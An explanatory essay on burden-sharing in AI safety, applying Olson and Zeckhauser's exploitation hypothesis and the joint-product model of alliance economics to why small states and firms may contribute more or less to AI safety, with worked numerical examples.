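# Private benefits and burden-sharing in AI safety: the joint-product model

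## What counts as a contribution to AI safety, and what counts as a fair share

The joint-product model comes from the economics of military alliances. It describes activities that produce both a good that everyone enjoys and a private benefit that goes only to whoever carries out the activity. Economists have used it to explain why some members of a group carry more of a common burden than others. The model is relevant to AI safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, because some small states and firms appear to do more, relative to their size, than larger ones. The standard theory of alliances predicts that small members will leave the work to large ones.

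Part of the puzzle concerns AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The British institute, which says it was the first of its kind, is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute, while Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the American one for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sums may cover different periods, but the American economy is several times larger. Singapore, a city-state, hosted the conference that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Among firms, Anthropic came first in a think tank's safety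 ranking in July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), though it is no longer small.

Whether cases like these form a pattern depends on what one counts as a contribution and what one divides it by. Economists do not appear to have estimated the joint-product model for AI, so claims about AI rest partly on inference from other fields.

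### Public goods, private benefits and free-riding

The supplier of a pure public good cannot keep anyone from enjoying it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for testing AI models comes close. The British institute released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, now work with it. An American tester who runs Inspect takes nothing from a British one. The method falls short of a pure public good mainly because a tester also needs engineers, computing power and access to a model, all of which are scarce.

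A private benefit goes only to the contributor. If a bank picks an AI supplier because of its safety record, that supplier gets the contract and its rivals get nothing. When the contributor is a state, a benefit is private if it stays within the country, so new orders for British testing firms are a private benefit to Britain, however many people there share in them.

Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company whose competitors improve their security. This makes the whole industry less vulnerable, including the company, but the company would rather not pay for such measures itself. Economists call the amount of the public good that the company receives from its competitors' efforts "spillin".

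Inspect may turn out to yield both kinds of gain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if it became the standard tool, British firms would have an edge, since they could hire people trained on it and work with the team that refines it. This is a forecast in an opinion piece that doesn't measure the edge. But it fits the joint-product model, because one activity produces a free tool for the world and an extra benefit for the country that paid.

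### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how well the idea of a public good fits AI safety worldwide. Much of its answer depends on distinguishing a core good from the tools that help supply it. One version of the core good is a world in which AI systems stay safe and under control. Like a stable climate, it benefits every country, including those that contributed nothing. The tools vary much more. Safety research needs computing power, money and specialists. Those who control these resources can withhold them, and using them for one project leaves less for others. The knowledge the research produces is easy to share, although intellectual property rights can restrict it for a time.

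Other groups have used the label "global public good" for different things. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety applied it to safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, applied it to scientific understanding of AI, and a Chinese report of July 2024 applied it to the capacity to govern AI. Two governments could therefore both say they are supplying AI safety as a global public good while paying for quite different things.

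Blomquist and colleagues also have reservations about the label. If safety is everyone's task, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may feel less responsible for it. Companies that expect to give their advances away may invest less in them. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a constraint on their development, much as some saw limits on emissions in the climate negotiations.

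Blomquist and colleagues describe a safety-capability paradox, which is their most awkward point for anyone who wants to count contributions. A better method for interpreting what happens inside a model can help people supervise it but also help them build a stronger one, so a state that fears its rivals has a reason to keep its safety research to itself. They suggest that advanced countries outside such rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", which would give some smaller states a role that the largest cannot easily fill. They add that the states with the most advanced AI are currently the ones in competition.

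Contributions also differ in how they combine, which economists call the aggregation rule. Under one rule, efforts add up, as with cuts in carbon emissions. Under another, only the best effort matters, so once somebody finds a reliable way to verify that a system is safe, a second discovery adds little. Under a third, the weakest effort sets the level for all, as it might if one careless jurisdiction let a dangerous system loose. AI Impacts (2016), borrowing a scheme from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, placed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI under the best-effort rule. It put restraint in racing for such an AI, and in capturing its benefits, into a separate class of goods that exist only while countries hold back. The rule matters when judging shares because spending measures what a contributor gives up, which may be a poor guide to how much safety results.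 A small state could devote a large part of its income to a best-effort problem and add nothing if a larger state solves it first.

### What contributors give and what they keep

**Published research** on how to make models more robust tends to shape practice well beyond the laboratory that paid for it, which is also why the laboratory may not fund it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that there is probably too little exploratory safety research, because it has large upfront costs and others profit from the results. The contributor keeps its staff's skills and whatever it decides not to publish, and it may gain much more if the work also improves its product. Blomquist and colleagues class incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output as safety work that is fairly easy to separate from capability, but they class reliability improvements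 as entangled with it. A firm that makes its model more reliable helps both safety and sales, and its budget will not show how much of the spending served each.

**Model testing** produces methods, findings and experience, which differ in how widely they can be shared. The methods can be open to all, as with Inspect. A finding may help everyone who uses a model if the developer repairs the fault before release; Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. But testers can also limit who sees their findings. Under an agreement in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments share information on the risks of advanced models and on good practice in testing. Any of this information that others cannot see is a club good, meaning that members can use it without depleting it and can exclude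 outsiders. Only the testers gain the experience of working on an unreleased model.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models, as a public good once it is in common use. The builder pays for experts' time and for checks that models have not already seen the questions, but regulators, corporate buyers and the public get much of the value. As models improve, the replacement questions have to be harder, and the builder still receives only a fraction of the benchmark's total value.

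**Standards work** includes drafting technical rules and convening people to agree on them. The public benefit depends on adoption, since a standard coordinates people only if others follow it. The finished text can be free for everyone to use, but only those who took part influence its wording. *The Singapore Consensus*, an earlier step of the same sort, grouped research priorities into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them once they are in use. Anyone can take up that agenda, while any credit for hosting the meeting goes to Singapore.

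**Funding** provides a public good only through what it buys, and official announcements combine very different purchases. The British package that included money for the AI Security Institute also had £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's critical infrastructure and economy. Both use AI against danger, but most of their protection stays in Britain, so adding them to Britain's contribution to global AI safety would mean counting a good deal of ordinary national defence.

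**Development speed given up** is the hardest contribution to see, because it consists of something a company did not do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. If *i*, *x* and *s* are the three shares, then

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1,

so whatever the laboratory takes from *x* it can give to customers or to safety. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's illustrative numbers, cutting *x* from 50 to 25 percent stretches that period from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is short because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Racing laboratories also share the risk of catastrophe, so each bears only part of the danger that its own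 speed adds, and the benefit of slowing down goes largely to others. The laboratory that slows keeps its own part of the reduced risk and loses ground in the race. It might also earn more by serving customers with the freed computing power, but Gan leaves that gain out of the laboratories' payoffs.

### Measuring size and fair share

For a state, the usual measure of size is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what its economy produces in a year. Firms are harder to compare. Revenue is the closest equivalent to income, but a young AI company may be funded mainly by investors, and a conglomerate may earn most of its revenue outside AI. Staff numbers make AI companies look small because they spend so much on chips. Computing power better reflects the scale of a firm's AI work, though outsiders can rarely observe how a firm divides it. The choice of measure can change how firms rank.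 If a conglomerate and a specialist AI firm each devote 5 percent of their AI computing power to safety, their contributions are equal by that measure, but the conglomerate will look far less generous when its contribution is measured against its total revenue.

There are two common measures of a fair share. By the first, actors do their part equally if each gives the same percentage of its income, and a smaller actor overcontributes if it gives a larger percentage than larger actors do. The second is based on benefits, so an actor that receives a tenth of the total benefit should bear a tenth of the total cost.

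Measuring fair shares by income or by benefit gives the same result when benefits are proportional to income. Private benefits are one reason they may not be. Suppose two states value lower AI risk in proportion to their incomes, but the smaller one also gains an export industry in testing services from its contribution. Its fair share is then larger when measured by benefit than when measured by income.

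| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly contribution to AI safety | $100 million | $20 million |
| Contribution as a share of income | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Share of total contributions | 83% | 17% |
| Value of lower risk | $500 million | $50 million |
| Private benefit | none | $100 million |
| Share of total benefits | 77% | 23% |

The small state gives too much relative to its income, since it gives twice the percentage that the large one gives. But it gives too little relative to its benefit, because it bears 17 percent of the cost and receives 23 percent of the benefit. Without the export industry, it would receive only 9 percent of the benefit and would be giving too much by both measures. The benefit measure is therefore more informative for the joint-product model, but it is much harder to apply, because statisticians record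 income while nobody has a good figure for what lower AI risk is worth to each country.

An actor can overcontribute relative to others without causing oversupply, which is a total larger than is best for the group. Suppose one more dollar from either state would lower the risk by an amount worth 95 cents to the large state and 10 cents to the small one, with no further private benefit. Together they would gain $1.05 from that dollar, but neither would spend it alone. The total therefore stays too low, even though the small state already gives double the large state's percentage. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) attributes underinvestment in AI safety to the same imbalance between concentrated costs and diffuse benefits.

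In an extreme case of Gan's model, a single laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all the laboratories jointly. Its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule binding every laboratory. The first laboratory gives up far more speed than its rivals do, and the industry still moves too fast.

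## The case that small actors will leave AI safety to large ones

In the summer of 1965, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser were working together at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military. Zeckhauser recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* (2015) that they were assigned to find an argument that would get America's NATO allies to spend more on the common defence. They disappointed their superiors by concluding that the allies were acting in their own interests. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) sets out their reasoning, which applies to AI safety with few changes.

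### Why the small ally stops first

The model treats defence as a pure public good within the alliance, because forces that deter the common enemy protect every ally at once. Each ally decides alone how much to buy, takes the others' purchases as given and considers only its own gain. Suppose that a unit of defence costs every ally the same amount, *c*. Let *v*ᵢ(*Q*) be what ally *i* would pay for one more unit when the alliance already has *Q* units; this value falls as *Q* grows. The ally buys as long as another unit is worth more to it than the unit costs, and stops when

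*v*ᵢ(*Q*) = *c*.

If the others have already bought so much that *v*ᵢ(*Q*) is below *c*, it buys nothing. Allies that acted as a single country would buy more, because they would count what each unit is worth to all of them. They would stop only when

*v*₁(*Q*) + *v*₂(*Q*) + … + *v*ₙ(*Q*) = *c*.

The gap between the two conditions explains why alliances have too little defence. Differences in size explain the unequal shares. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same income per person. If Big Atlantis has twice the population, it would be willing to pay twice as much for the same extra protection. The illustrative figures below are in millions of dollars.

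| Units the alliance has | Value of one more to Big Atlantis | Value of one more to Little Atlantis | Value to both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 12 units and Little Atlantis 6. If they bought the same amounts as allies, they would have 18 units between them, and each would be paying $2 million for a last unit worth less than that to itself. So both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total reaches 12, but Little Atlantis keeps going, because a unit is then worth only $1 million to it and Big Atlantis will replace whatever it withdraws. Big Atlantis ends up buying all 12 units. Little Atlantis gets a third of the benefit without paying, and the alliance is 6 units short of the 18 that would be best for the pair.

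The exploitation prediction is that large members of a group carry a larger share of a common burden, relative to their income, than small ones. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Little Atlantis supplies nothing only because the example leaves out income effects. Paying for 12 units leaves Big Atlantis with less money for everything else, so it is less willing to buy another. Getting those 12 units free is like a rise in income for Little Atlantis, which may spend some of the gain on defence. These effects narrow the gap but do not close it. Suppose Big Atlantis supplied exactly twice as much as Little Atlantis, so that both gave the same percentage of income. Their citizens would have the same amount left per person and would value another unit equally. Big Atlantis, with twice as many citizens, would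 still value that unit twice as highly while paying the same price. Either Big Atlantis would want to buy more or Little Atlantis would want to buy less, so the percentages could not stay equal.

*Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) gives a short general proof that richer contributors give a larger fraction of their income. If members have the same preferences and are equally good at producing the public good, all contributors end up with the same amount, *x*, for private spending. A contributor with income *w* therefore gives the fraction 1 − *x*/*w*, which rises with *w*. In the paper's example, three members have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and *x* is 5/3. The richest gives 44 percent of its income and the middle one gives 17 percent. The poorest gives nothing because its income is already below 5/3.

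This result is too extreme to describe real countries, since it implies that every contributing state would have the same sum left after paying its share. The proof shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. The result also depends on members having the same preferences. When Buchholz and Sandler gave the poorest member a much stronger preference for the public good, that member contributed the most and the richest contributed nothing.

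Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception. A country may value defence so highly that it would spend all of any extra income on it. Free protection from allies then does not reduce its own effort, and the shares stay proportionate. They thought all-out war could have this effect, and gave the example of Britain, which kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation increasingly strengthened its side. AI safety would fit this exception only if governments saw the danger as close to a wartime emergency. Britain's extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute is far below wartime levels of spending.

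### The test on NATO

To test the prediction, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP) and by the percentage of GNP they spent on defence in 1964. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 and statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For 1960, the correlation was 0.635. Differences in income per person did not explain the result.

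With only 14 countries, though, one or two can change the correlation a lot. The 1964 correlation falls to 0.19 without the largest and the smallest ally, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which was fighting to keep its colonies and spent 7.7 percent. The test supports the prediction but cannot show how strong the tendency is.

Their other results help show where the prediction should hold. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assigned contributions in full, or to exceed them by more, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, one dataset showed a strong link between size and generosity, and another showed a weaker link that was not statistically significant.

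The pattern reversed for NATO's shared depots and pipelines, where smaller members tended to give a larger percentage of their income (a correlation of −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser had expected a difference because members had agreed in advance what percentage of each new facility each would pay, so a small ally that wanted another pipeline did not have to bear the whole cost. The facilities also stood in continental Europe, and the host countries eventually owned them. A government that funds its own AI safety institute has no such arrangement and pays the full cost of every extra test, as NATO members did for their main forces.

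### Why large members cannot simply insist

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually have a stronger position than the largest one in bargaining over who pays for the common defence. The large ally values that defence most, so withdrawing its own forces would hurt it more than anyone else. It also has less to gain from bargaining, because a small ally can add only a little, while a small ally that holds out may keep a very large contribution coming. The large ally can't easily threaten to leave a small one undefended either, because the treaty already commits it and the small ally's fall would strengthen the enemy.

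They also thought moral appeals would fail, because low contributions reflect national interests rather than bad character. Zeckhauser later noted that the biggest member can apply some pressure, especially when the sums are small and members can easily agree to a plea for everyone to contribute.

The United States would be in a similar position if it wanted, say, Singapore to pay more for AI safety. A threat to stop testing American models would not be credible, since Americans would be among the first to suffer from a failure. The United States could restrict Singapore's access to models or test results, but it could not stop Singapore from benefiting from lower global risk.

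### From defence to AI safety

For states, the argument starts from how concentrated AI development is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, in the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2 percent to China.

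A small state without a frontier developer has little direct control over how dangerous the leading systems are, and it gets little of the benefit from reducing that danger. If benefits are proportional to income, a state with 1 percent of the world's income gains one cent from each dollar of global benefit. It will pay for safety work only if each dollar spent yields more than $100 of benefit worldwide. The threshold for a state with a quarter of the world's income is $4.

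Large states may therefore act even if nobody joins them. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and incentive to supply a public good whatever others do. They suggest that great powers might supply AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. A small state that expects this has even less reason to contribute.

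Where the weakest effort sets the level of safety for everyone, a tiny state's rules would matter to the whole world. But its share of the benefit would be no larger, so it would still tend to do too little.

Safety knowledge is also easy to copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety research consists mostly of intangible assets such as algorithms, and that economists consistently find more spillover from these than from other assets. If a leading laboratory publishes a way to make models refuse dangerous requests, a trailing firm can adopt it without repeating the leader's failed experiments, though it cannot copy what the leader keeps secret.

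Bengio and colleagues describe a wider market failure in which much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. If someone uses a model to make fake intimate images, the price of the product does not account for the harm to the victim. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money preventing it. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face similar pressure if they believe other countries are putting speed first.

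This analysis predicts too little safety work from firms of every size. Predicting that small firms will do the least for their size requires a further assumption, that large firms have more to lose from a shared disaster. If a serious accident at any company would stop AI sales everywhere, a firm with half the market would lose 25 times as much as a firm with 2 percent, so the same reduction in risk would be worth 25 times as much to it. The argument would be much weaker if customers punished only the company responsible, because each firm would then be protecting mainly itself.

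### Leaders and followers in a race

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a different kind of contribution, holding back. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Being further above the threshold never lowers this risk and may raise it. Each firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

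The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race ahead from the threshold. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, joint restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, while a race in which both always go at full speed is not. Between the two values, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

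In the equilibrium with restraint, the firm that is behind always races. If safety is not too far behind, the leader may race for a while but then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Only the leader's position determines the risk, so the follower can race without adding danger. Racing earns the follower more and shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to pause. The follower therefore free-rides on the leader's restraint until the firms are level, after which they hold back together.

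The leader's restraint is also conditional. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. Per unit of its initial profit rate, the leader's expected discounted profits are 0.3396 if it keeps pace with safety until the rival draws level and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader therefore races from the start, although doing so raises its expected profits by only about 1.5 percent.

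Secrecy makes restraint even harder. When firms can hide new models for a time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, joint restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough.

The model partly supports the exploitation prediction, because the actor with the most influence over the risk carries the burden. But a follower is a firm with weaker technology, which may be a very large company. The model also leaves out who pays for safety research. Both firms have an interest in faster safety progress, because it widens the range of conditions in which restraint can last, but the model assumes a fixed rate of progress.

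### Small actors that contribute anyway

Anyone who holds this position has to explain why Britain funds a large testing institute and Singapore convenes researchers. The simplest explanation is that the sums are trivial. Even if Britain spent the whole £120 million in one year, that would be about 0.004 percent of its national income of roughly £3 trillion. Luxembourg, the least generous ally in 1964, spent a share of its income on defence more than 400 times as large. Olson and Zeckhauser remarked that a small country can buy prestige cheaply when the total cost is low.

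A comparison of government budgets may also miss most of what the United States supplies, because American companies do so much of the world's safety research. This is a fair defence of the theory, but if present budgets are too small to test the exploitation prediction, they cannot support it either.

Another reply is that small contributors benefit privately from what they contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser accepted that national benefits make contributions larger and less disproportionate. They even concluded that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with larger forces, since each member also arms against its allies. A defender of the exploitation prediction can therefore grant that Britain hopes to gain an industry from its testing work. The disagreement is then about whether such gains usually outweigh the advantage of waiting for others to contribute.

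Or the pattern may not last. In the basic model, an ally spends less as its spillin grows. Britain may be paying for tests now because few other governments do. If so, it should cut back once larger states start paying for similar work and sharing the results. If it kept spending as much as before, that would be hard to explain with the pure public good model.

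## The case that private benefits can reverse the pattern

In 1964, Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 NATO members in Olson and Zeckhauser's ranking and the second-highest defence burden. It was trying to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a goal unrelated to the alliance's purposes. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that the extra forces might still strengthen NATO. If so, Portugal was supplying some common defence as a by-product of something it wanted for itself. They treated such national benefits as a qualification to their theory, but later economists built them into it. The revised theory gives a reason why a small state might pay for AI safety even when it could leave the cost to larger ones.

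### Several products from one budget

*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) credits a 1967 article by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou and *Impurity of Defense* (Sandler, 1977) with the idea that defence spending yields several outputs, some more public than others. *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler and Cauley, 1975) classed some defence spending as an impure public good, meaning that the provider can withhold part of the benefit or that each member's benefit shrinks as more members share it.

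Nuclear deterrence comes closest to a pure public good, because a credible threat of retaliation that protects fifteen allies can protect a sixteenth without weakening. Conventional troops are harder to share, because the same army has to spread out to guard a longer border and its government can send it elsewhere. Some forces help only the country that pays for them. Sandler and Murdoch's examples include the British forces in the Falkland Islands, 12,000 kilometres from Britain, and the build-up of Greek and Turkish forces to protect their respective parts of Cyprus.

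The joint-product model describes the mix of benefits with one ratio, the benefits a provider can keep from others divided by all the benefits of its defence activity. The old predictions about free-riding apply when the ratio is near zero, but when it is near one, an ally gets little protection that it has not paid for. An AI safety institute falls between the two, since anyone can use its published methods but its government can move its staff to a purely domestic problem.

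### The joint-product condition

The general form of the model comes from *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984). An actor divides its income between ordinary private goods and an activity that costs *p* per unit. In the notation of a 2001 survey by Sandler and Keith Hartley, each unit of the activity yields *α* units of a private output and *β* units of a public one. Let *v*ₓ be what the actor would pay for one more unit of the private output, and *v*_Z what it would pay for one more unit of the public output, given what everyone supplies. The actor contributes until

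*α* *v*ₓ + *β* *v*_Z = *p*.

If the left side is below *p* even for the first unit, the actor contributes nothing. The pure public good model is the special case in which *α* is zero.

Little Atlantis, the small ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's example, bought no defence because another unit cost $2 million and was worth only $1 million to it. If a unit stationed at home also guarded its fishing grounds, and that protection was worth $1.2 million to it, the unit would be worth $2.2 million in all and Little Atlantis would buy it. It would keep buying until the fishing grounds were so well guarded that another unit was no longer worth the price. However many units Big Atlantis bought for its own coast, Little Atlantis would still need its own to guard its fishing grounds.

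Little Atlantis can therefore free ride only on the public output. Cornes and Sandler preferred the term "easy riders" because most members of a group contribute something, though less than would be best for the group.

Private benefits also matter when one contributor gives money to another. Suppose a large state gives a small one $10 million with no conditions, and both already contribute more than that to a pure public good. The economist Peter Warr showed in 1981 that the total stays the same, because the small state contributes $10 million more and the large one $10 million less. Cornes and Sandler applied Warr's result to national saving and found that it fails when savers also benefit privately from what they save. By the same reasoning, a transfer could raise the total supply of AI safety if it went to a state with a strong private motive to contribute.

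### When the efforts of others raise one's own

In the joint-product model, Britain might maintain or even increase its spending on AI testing after larger states start similar work.

An increase in what others supply affects an actor in three ways. The actor already has more of the public output, so it values another unit less. It is better off, so it can afford more of everything, including its own contribution. And the larger public supply may change how much it wants the private output. Economists call the two outputs complements if more of one makes the actor willing to pay more for the other, and substitutes if it makes the actor willing to pay less.

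Cornes and Sandler worked out when the complementary effect wins. Suppose others supply one more unit of the public output, and set aside the gain in income. Let *d* be the resulting fall in what the actor would pay for a further unit of the public output, and *m* the rise in what it would pay for a unit of the private one. The actor increases its own effort if

*α* *m* > *β* *d*.

So the actor is more likely to increase its effort in response to others' contributions when each unit of activity produces a lot of private output. If the outputs are substitutes, *m* is negative and the actor cuts back, unless the income effect outweighs this.

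NATO's change of doctrine in 1967 illustrates what makes outputs complementary. The alliance had relied on threatening a devastating nuclear response to any Soviet advance into its territory. Under the new doctrine, flexible response, it would answer an attack in measured steps, starting with conventional forces where possible. An ally needed its own troops for the opening stage, and one that neglected them became a weak point that might invite an attack. Cornes and Sandler expected that, under flexible response, an ally would cut its spending less when its partners spent more, or would even increase it.

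For AI, the direction probably depends on which private benefit a state wants. A country that hopes to sell testing services gains more from a skilled institute when other countries also take testing seriously, because their rules create customers. It might therefore keep contributing as others join in. A government that contributes mainly for prestige is likely to lose interest, much as the pure public good model predicts, because hosting the only international meeting on AI safety brings more attention than hosting one of twelve. Both predictions are inferences from the theory, and nobody appears to have measured either effect.

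Cornes and Sandler also questioned the common view that free-riding gets worse as a group grows. They measured easy riding by dividing what members actually contribute by what would be best for all of them. In a case they drew with strongly complementary outputs, this ratio rises as the group grows from two members to four, so easy riding lessens. They claimed only that growth can raise or lower the ratio. The spread of AI safety institutes to more countries therefore need not weaken each one's effort.

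They also show that two actors with the same income and tastes can settle into an arrangement in which one supplies most of the public good and the other very little, even without private benefits. Each responds sensibly to what it expects of the other, and the roles could as easily have been swapped. It is therefore risky to infer motives from shares. When two similar states contribute very different amounts to AI safety, the difference may reflect which of them started first.

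### A weaker link between size and burden

Sandler and Murdoch predict that the link between an ally's size and its burden weakens as the excludable part of the benefits grows, because every ally then has to pay for its own protection, whatever the size of its economy. This effect alone does not make the small actor give the larger share.

Private benefits that are proportional to income can narrow the gap between the shares of income that large and small actors spend, but they cannot push the small actor's share above the large one's. Suppose an activity yields no public output, so each actor is buying something only for itself. If a large and a small actor value it in proportion to their incomes, both will spend the same percentage of income. If the activity also yields some public output, the large actor has an extra reason to contribute, because it values that output more, and the small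 one has an extra reason to wait, so the large actor again spends the higher percentage.

In 2000, Greece and Turkey spent 3.6 and 3.7 percent of GDP on their armed forces, while Britain spent 2.4 percent and Germany 1.5 percent. Buchholz and Sandler explain this with the joint-product model. Old grievances between Greece and Turkey gave each a private reason to arm, on top of the protection their forces gave the alliance. This private benefit was large relative to the size of their economies, as it was for Portugal in 1964.

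The explanation is plausible, but a private motive is easy to find once we know who spent the most. Testing the model requires evidence, independent of the spending, that the private benefit exists.

Buchholz and Sandler also proved a general result about private benefits, which they call co-benefits. Their examples are the satisfaction that donors get from giving and the cleaner local air that comes with cutting carbon emissions. They assume that all actors have the same income and basic preferences. Actor *i* contributes *z* and receives a co-benefit worth *k*ᵢ*h*(*z*), where the number *k*ᵢ is the only difference between actors. The function *h* rises with the contribution, but each further unit adds no more than the one before.

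Every actor loses some enjoyment when it gives up another dollar of private spending, but the co-benefit offsets part of that loss, and offsets more when *k*ᵢ is large. An actor with a high *k*ᵢ therefore needs less of the public good to make the sacrifice worthwhile. It behaves like an actor with a stronger preference for the public good, so for any given total supply, it spends less privately and contributes more. In equilibrium, the actors with the largest co-benefits carry the largest burdens, and Buchholz and Sandler describe them as exploited by the others.

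The proof assumes equal incomes, so it shows the direction of the co-benefits' effect but not whether that effect can outweigh a difference in income. In the paper's example with incomes of 1, 2 and 3, differences in preference for the public good itself do outweigh the difference in income. Actor *i* has utility *x* *G*^*a*ᵢ, where *x* is its private spending, *G* is the total supply of the public good and *a*ᵢ measures how strongly it prefers that good. The preference is 1 for the poorest actor, 1/3 for the middle one and 1/6 for the richest. The poorest then gives 2/5 (40% of its income), the middle one gives 1/5 (10%) and the richest gives nothing.

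When preferences differ less, size and preference can cancel out. In *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016), a working paper that preceded the published article, one actor has an income of 1 and the other an income of 2. The richer one has half the preference for the public good, and both give a quarter of their income. In this type of model, the share of income an actor gives depends on its income multiplied by its preference, so a state with a fiftieth of another's income would need more than fifty times the preference to give the larger share. That condition is hard to meet if the preference is for lower AI risk, since there is no obvious reason why Singaporeans should care fifty times as much about it as Americans do. It is easier to meet for private benefits, because some of them don't depend on a state's size.

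### How large the private benefit must be

A constructed example, with numbers chosen for illustration and taken from no study, shows how much private benefit a reversal needs. An actor with income *I* contributes *q* at a price of 1 per unit, and *Q* is the total from all actors. Its utility is

ln(*I* − *q*) + *b* ln *Q* + *c* ln *q*,

where *b* is the weight it puts on safety and *c* is the weight it puts on its private benefit. (The letter *c* is no longer a cost.) The logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage changes count equally, whatever the starting amount. If *c* is 0.05, for instance, doubling the contribution brings a private benefit as good as a rise of about 3.5 percent in everything else the actor spends. The same value of *c* for a large and a small actor therefore means that their private benefits are in proportion to their size.

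An actor that contributes at all does so until one more unit costs it as much utility as it brings. Multiplied through by *q*, this condition becomes

*q*/(*I* − *q*) = *b* *q*/*Q* + *c*.

The left side rises with the percentage of income the actor gives, and *q*/*Q* on the right is the actor's share of the total supply. If *c* is the same for both actors, the one that supplies more of the total must also give a higher percentage of its income, which is the exploitation prediction.

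Now suppose a large actor L and a small actor S give equal percentages. Each one's share of the total supply must then equal its share of their combined income. The left sides of their two conditions are the same, so the right sides must be the same too, which requires

*c*_S − *c*_L = *b*(*I*_L − *I*_S)/(*I*_L + *I*_S).

This is the reversal threshold. If *c*_S rises further, the small actor contributes more, and the large one contributes less because it receives more spillin. The small actor therefore gives the larger share of its income exactly when its *c* exceeds the large actor's by more than the amount on the right.

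For incomes of 90 and 10 and a *b* of 0.1, the threshold is 0.08.

| *c* for the large actor | *c* for the small actor | Large actor gives | Small actor gives | Total supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1% | 0% | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 12.7% | 5.2% | 12.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 12.2% | 13.9% | 12.4 |

Equal private benefits lead the small actor to contribute, but it still gives less than half the percentage that the large actor gives. The pattern reverses only in the last row, where the small actor's private benefit is three times as large relative to its size.

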